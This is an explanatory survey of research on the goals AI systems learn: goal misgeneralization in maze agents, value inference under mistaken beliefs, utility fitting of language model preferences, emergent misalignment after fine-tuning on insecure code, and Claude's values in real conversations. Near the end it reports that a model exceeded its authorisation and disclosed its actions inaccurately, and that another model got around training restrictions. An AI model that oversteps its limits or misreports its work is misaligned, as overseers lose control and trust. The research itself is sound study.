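A few informative levels can make a large difference. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why such levels might be too rare to help. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner and never finds cheese elsewhere averages 0.99. Training never reaches a perfect score exactly, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well produce this mouse.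 In mazes where the cheese is nearly always elsewhere, the mouse's average falls almost to zero. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that if the share of mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, an agent with the wrong goal can still meet the training standard.

Their remedy is to train the agent on the mazes where it has the most regret, the shortfall from the best possible score that Riemer and colleagues measured in rock-paper-scissors. An adversary picks mazes to maximize regret, and the agent learns to minimize it. The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't, so the adversary would keep picking mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A second theorem shows that if training gets the worst-case regret close enough to its minimum, the agent can't have this kind of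 wrong goal in any maze the adversary could choose.

The method helped but did not always work. With ordinary training, mice learned to seek the cheese only when it was away from the corner in about 10% of mazes, whereas every regret-based version succeeded at 1%. But in a keys-and-chests task, one version did worse than ordinary training. It had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts, which rarely went well. The method also assumes that someone can supply the right reward in the unusual cases. This is easy for cheese, but for something like a patient's welfare, the unusual cases may be the ones people disagree about.

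The goals an agent learns also depend on its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a second object. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object the agent would usually reach in 90% of the remaining pairs.

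Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. The learning rule for the gosling's predictor gives a simple picture of why, though Brown and Young's own model is more elaborate. Suppose each object is worth the sum of its colour and shape, all features start at 0, and training adjusts both features of the goal equally until their sum is 1:

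| First goal | Second goal | Red | Black | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | black cross | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| red plus | black cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| red cross | black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| black cross | red cross | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the third row, the cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so black has to make up only part of the difference. The agent ends up preferring red things to black ones, although it trained on a black object last, and it prefers black things to red ones if the training order is reversed.

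There is no general rule for which feature an agent will pick. Brown and Young's agents usually generalised more by shape than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent that learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

### Inferring values from someone who sees things differently

An agent can also infer a goal from people's behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, but this usually assumes that the people understand their situation as well as the agent does. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption leads to wrong conclusions about values. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through buildings,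 which are unlocked. She thinks they are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows they are unlocked concludes that she likes fast food.

A simpler case shows how large the error can be. Anna walks to the library by a ten-minute route past a park, although an alley would get her there in four. Suppose each minute of walking costs her half a point, and the park is worth 5 points to her if she likes parks and nothing if she doesn't. The observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that she does. With the same choice rule as in the food-truck example and β = 1, someone who knows about the alley takes the long route with probability 0.88 if she likes parks and 0.05 if she doesn't. An observer who assumes that Anna knows about the alley will therefore conclude that there is an 82% chance she likes parks.

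Another observer thinks there is an even chance that she has never noticed the alley, in which case she would take the long route whatever she likes:

| Likes parks | Has noticed the alley | Probability before | Takes the long route | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10% | 0.88 | 15% |
| yes | no | 10% | 1 | 16% |
| no | yes | 40% | 0.05 | 3% |
| no | no | 40% | 1 | 66% |

This observer puts the chance that she likes parks at 31% and thinks she probably missed the alley. Watching her longer widens the difference between the observers. If she takes the same route the next day, the first observer becomes 99% sure that she likes parks, while the second stays at 31%. A robot that reasoned like the first observer would have no reason to mention the alley to her.

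In general, the usual method infers a reward function R from a path ζ, using the true facts about which actions lead where, T. Rane and colleagues add the person's *construal*, T̃, a simplified version of those facts that the person actually plans with. They infer both at once:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

They also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner could do in the real task if it ignores the construal. The limit is proportional to the product of the largest difference between T and T̃, the largest possible reward, and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. This last factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9, so the potential error is much greater when people plan far ahead. The upper limit doesn't show that errors of this size are common.

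Rane and colleagues tested the idea in grids with large blue blocks, some of which had light blue notches that a walker could pass through. Each simulated walker preferred either a pink or a yellow goal, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid, so it could reach the pink goal in only one of three grids. The usual method inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink, because the walker had gone to the pink goal when it could reach it.

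The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's judgements of preference correlated 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the usual method's.

These correlations rest on only four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not pay attention to the notches and that everyone went to their favourite colour if they thought they could get there. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The joint method had the same help, because its designers specified which feature people might miss. Rane and colleagues accept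 that a real situation has countless such features.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) presents a method for inferring what a person tends to notice from their behaviour, and tests it in a driving simulator.

### Shared concepts and the choice of a goal

Someone who treats a notched block as solid has a false belief about it, but doesn't necessarily lack a concept. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. They give the example of a young child who thinks that pouring juice into a taller glass makes more juice. The child and an adult may both want to divide the juice equally but disagree about which portions are equal. Rane and colleagues connect this with symbol grounding, because two speakers can use the same word without having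 the same concept.

This is convincing for any system that has to work out what people want. It is less convincing as a condition for serving people's interests, since a thermostat can keep a family comfortable without any concept of comfort. A shared concept is not enough either, since the agent that collected too many keys could also recognise chests.

In these small worlds, the training signal determines which concept an agent pursues only if the training situations distinguish between the possible concepts. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which features are easiest to learn and on what the agent learned first. A language model may resolve such ambiguities differently because it starts its later training with many concepts, while these agents began with almost none.

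The same ambiguity could arise with helpfulness. Suppose a robot guide gets a reward whenever it brings someone to the place that person prefers. If everyone in training knows about the unlocked buildings, they already go where they prefer, so the guide would earn as much by taking people where they usually go as by taking them where they want to go. A guide that learned the first goal would take Alice to the fast-food restaurant, even if it could infer that she would rather be at the bakery. Training it with some people who don't know about the buildings would separate the two goals, as moving a few coins did in CoinRun. But if the restaurant's owner paid for the training and rewarded the guide for every customer it delivered, inferring Alice's preference would help the guide keep her away from the unlocked doors.

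## What language models value and pursue

A language model can usually explain why it would be wrong to read a friend's diary. To find out whether models also act on concepts such as honesty, harm and consent, researchers have offered them choices, changed their training and studied how they behave when people use them.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

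They then looked for a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Their method assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference into a probability. It gives 50% for a difference of 0, 69% for 0.5, 84% for 1 and 93% for 1.5.

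Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. A model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak 84% of the time, and the kayak over ten dollars 69% of the time. The utility of the fall in poverty is therefore 1 higher than that of the kayak, which is 0.5 higher than that of the ten dollars. This makes the fall in poverty 1.5 higher than the ten dollars, so the model should choose it over the money 93% of the time. If it does, one utility scale fits all three choices. If it usually picks the ten dollars, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities fits them well.

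In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a circle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Utilities also predicted choices better in more capable models, and could be predicted from the models' internal activity with linear probes. The utilities changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, rephrased them or put unrelated software logs in front of them. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems of their own.

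Some of the utilities were alarming. To compare the lives of people in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for N lives in each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b.

As an invented example, if a is 1 for both Japan and the United States and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as e^2.3, or about 10, American lives. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate for GPT-4o, which also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such rates are sensitive to small errors, since a difference in b of 1.6 instead of 2.3 would give 5 lives instead of 10. They are also inferred from the pattern of many choices, and the researchers note that the same model may deny the preference when asked directly.

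### When the choices change

A model with no preference must still answer "A" or "B", and some models tend to pick the same position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. Mazeika and colleagues average the results over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They argue that always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference, because utilities predict choices better after this averaging. But a model that ignored the options altogether would also average 50% for each option.

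When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and let them answer that they had none or that it depended, the models gave such answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A ranking can therefore look orderly even though the model would have declined to make many of the choices behind it. Some of these neutral answers may come from training to avoid taking sides, so they don't prove indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), reversing the order of the answer scale or changing the response format greatly changed models' answers to survey questions about cultural values.

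Mazeika and colleagues tested changes in wording, but models are normally used for some task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

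People also change what they say when they write on someone else's behalf. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. Either way, an exchange rate measured in one setting doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. The broad order did hold across settings, with saving a life ranked above receiving money and receiving money above debt. Nearly everyone who writes about these outcomes agrees on that order, so it is also the one a model would most easily learn from text.

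Another way to test a preference is to strengthen one of the options. Someone who prefers a job to its rival should still prefer it after a pay rise. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements and checked whether the model chose each version at least as often as the weaker ones. The table shows how often the whole series of seven passed:

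| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The models tested could identify the stronger of two versions of the same outcome, picking it 97% of the time on average when the two were compared directly. They were much less consistent when the comparison involved a third statement. GPT-5.4 also did worse than the smaller Mini. This counts against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale, though developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

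This test is strict because a single drop, even from 50% to 48%, fails a series that otherwise rises. It is also lenient because a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little from one version to the next, which may explain part of its high score.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model has several preference rankings instead of one. That would fit Trhlik and colleagues' results, in which each task produced its own fairly orderly set of choices.

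### From answers to actions

Even a perfectly consistent ranking describes only how a model answers questions about outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and found that a single ranking predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, but it also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

Stated values have a similar weakness. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asked models about their values in 4,941 everyday scenarios and then had them write what they would say. The dialogue often didn't match the stated values, even when the models reasoned about those values first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. Similarly, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that models in simple grid worlds often represented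 the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Models had the same difficulty predicting what Mary would do with the mouldy chips.

Such a mismatch could mean that a model lacks the value, or that it has the value but fails to apply it. Changing a model's training gives better evidence, because researchers can see which parts of its behavior change together.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

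In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

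Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code is not enough to cause the change. Models whose training data presented the insecure code as educational did not change either. Insecure code helps a student who has asked to study it but harms a website's owner when it is slipped into their site. The change therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant who wrote it.

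The original training data fit at least two patterns, "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms people". As with the coin at the end of every level, a model could succeed in training by learning either pattern. The models learned at least some of the broader one.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the change to the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion may not fully explain it, because the educational version also trains the model to produce flawed code but does not do similar damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a more specific explanation. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then strengthened individual features in the original model to see which pushed it towards misalignment.

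The most effective feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona," responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Among prompts designed to make a model break its rules, it responded most to those that asked the model to take on a different character. Strengthening a feature that already existed could produce misconduct, so fine-tuning on the insecure code only had to make a malicious character more active, not teach the model what one is like.

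A model needs much of the same knowledge to play a convincing villain as to be a kind assistant. A character who gives cruel advice has to know what would hurt, and a liar has to keep track of what is true. Neither explanation of emergent misalignment therefore requires the model to have lost its concepts of harm and honesty. Researchers can check this by asking the model to judge which of two replies is kinder, before and after fine-tuning. If its judgements are equally accurate, it has kept the concept even though its behaviour has changed, just as the pain detector still detects pain when someone reverses its output to the pump.

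Unlike the pump, the models changed in many ways at once. Training on one kind of harm also changed their answers about other things, which suggests that the concept of a harmful character connects these behaviours inside the model. Concepts may therefore strongly influence how the effects of training spread, even if they don't determine whether the models become kinder or crueller.

### Values in real conversations

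Questionnaires and fine-tuning experiments are artificial, so in *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked at how people used Anthropic's Claude models. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model removed those in which Claude's replies depended mainly on facts, leaving 308,210.

To protect users' privacy, Claude itself then read the conversations and listed the values in them. The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or appropriate that seemed to influence a reply. If someone complained that their job didn't match their role and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". The method produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

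Many of the others depended on the task. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred with how often it would occur if it had nothing to do with the task. With invented numbers, suppose that 500 of 10,000 conversations are about relationships and that "healthy boundaries" appears in 200. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 10 conversations. If they coincide in 60, the standardised difference is

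(60 − 10) / √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95) = 16.4,

well above the threshold of 4.33 that the researchers used. "Healthy boundaries" was in fact strongly associated with relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" with questions about controversial events.

Claude's replies also depended on the values that users expressed:

| Response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
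| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |

In the remaining conversations, users expressed no clear values. When Claude was supportive, it expressed the same value as the user in about 20% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Claude mostly resisted strongly when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

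The supportive cases are weak evidence of what Claude pursues, because the labelling instructions counted helping a user achieve a value as expressing that value. An assistant that did whatever it was asked would therefore appear to have thousands of values. Cases where Claude resists a user are better evidence, because a model that only followed its users would not bring up "harm prevention" when someone asked for hacking techniques.

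Resistance could still come from a learned habit of refusing certain requests. Using rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", the researchers found conversations in which people may have evaded Claude's safeguards. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may find helpfulness in its own replies too readily. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, but judging whether a label fits a reply is easier than establishing what caused the reply.

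### A model that exceeded its authority

An assistant that only talks can do less damage than one that carries out long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that carries out such tasks, from its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

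The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that the company gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision.

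The problem doesn't seem confined to one model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September, when a different OpenAI model got around restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. It also reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute.

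These accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra rest on what OpenAI told the press, without rates or descriptions of the tests, so they don't show how often the model exceeded its authority. OpenAI has not identified the cause, but training for persistence may also have weakened the model's respect for limits. Suppose an agent has permission to edit one payroll file, but the repair requires a change to another. If training rewards finished repairs, it favours an agent that edits both. Bugs and missing permissions both keep the agent from its reward, and it will learn to treat them differently only if training also rewards stopping to ask.

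It is also possible that the model misunderstood what it was authorised to do. Researchers could test this by giving another copy of the model the record of the task and asking it whether each step was authorised. If the copy correctly identified the forbidden edit, the model had the concept it needed, and the problem was how that concept affected its actions. If not, better training on what permission covers might be enough to fix the problem.

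### Do human concepts make human goals easier to instil?

According to Mazeika and colleagues, many researchers came to think that teaching machines human values was no longer such a difficult problem, because language models seemed to pick up human norms from text as they improved. Mazeika and colleagues reject this view because of the values they found in models, but there is a reasonable argument for it. The CoinRun agent apparently learned the easier goal. For a model that already has a concept of someone's welfare, a goal defined in terms of that welfare may be easier to learn, so modest training could be enough to select it.

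Huang and colleagues provide some support for the hopeful argument. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these broad aims appeared in conversation as specific concerns such as "patient wellbeing" and "epistemic humility". The researchers take this as a sign that Claude generally behaves as intended. Emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples can bring out a broadly malicious character, also supports part of the argument, because good examples might bring out a broadly considerate character in the same way.

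Mazeika and colleagues' own training experiment had more mixed results. They simulated a citizens' assembly with a language model, using profiles from the US census, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the assembly's votes on about 10,000 questions. When the fine-tuned model chose between A and B on other questions about the same set of outcomes, it agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before. But when asked open-ended questions, it named the option with the highest utility, as implied by its A-or-B choices, only 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

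The sceptical view is that a model's conduct depends on the role it has adopted or on what its training rewarded. Ajayi and colleagues trace the idea of roles to work by Murray Shanahan and others, who proposed in 2023 that a language model learns many characters from text and plays one of them in a conversation. On this view, the considerate assistant is one character among many, and a different prompt or a little more training can replace it. This fits the insecure-code experiments and the way preferences changed with the writing task. But Ajayi and colleagues also cite evidence that such characters correspond to stable representations inside models, and if a model kept up the same role whatever the task or user, that role would be hard to distinguish from a set of goals.

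Both views accept that models have learned human concepts, but they disagree about how those concepts affect what a model pursues when its training fits more than one goal. An experiment could test this with an invented custom, so that researchers control which models know about it. The custom could be that shop assistants in an imaginary country mention the cheapest item first, unless the customer is buying a gift and would be embarrassed by talk of prices. One model is pretrained on text that includes stories and essays about the custom, and an otherwise identical model is pretrained without them. Both are then trained on the same sales conversations, in which the assistant always mentions the cheapest item first and nobody is buying a gift.

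If the first model is the only one that avoids mentioning prices to people buying gifts, then knowing the custom has affected what it learned to do, as the hopeful view predicts. The researchers could then reward it for selling expensive items, or tell it to play a pushy salesman. If it soon mentions prices to everyone but can still explain why this is rude, its behaviour follows the reward or the role, as the sceptics expect.

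A last group of customers would be buying gifts but would say that they have little money and that talking about prices doesn't embarrass them. A model that had only learned to play a polite shop assistant would probably still avoid the subject. A model that was trying to spare people embarrassment would have no reason to avoid it, and one that cared about the customers more generally would tell them which gift was cheapest.
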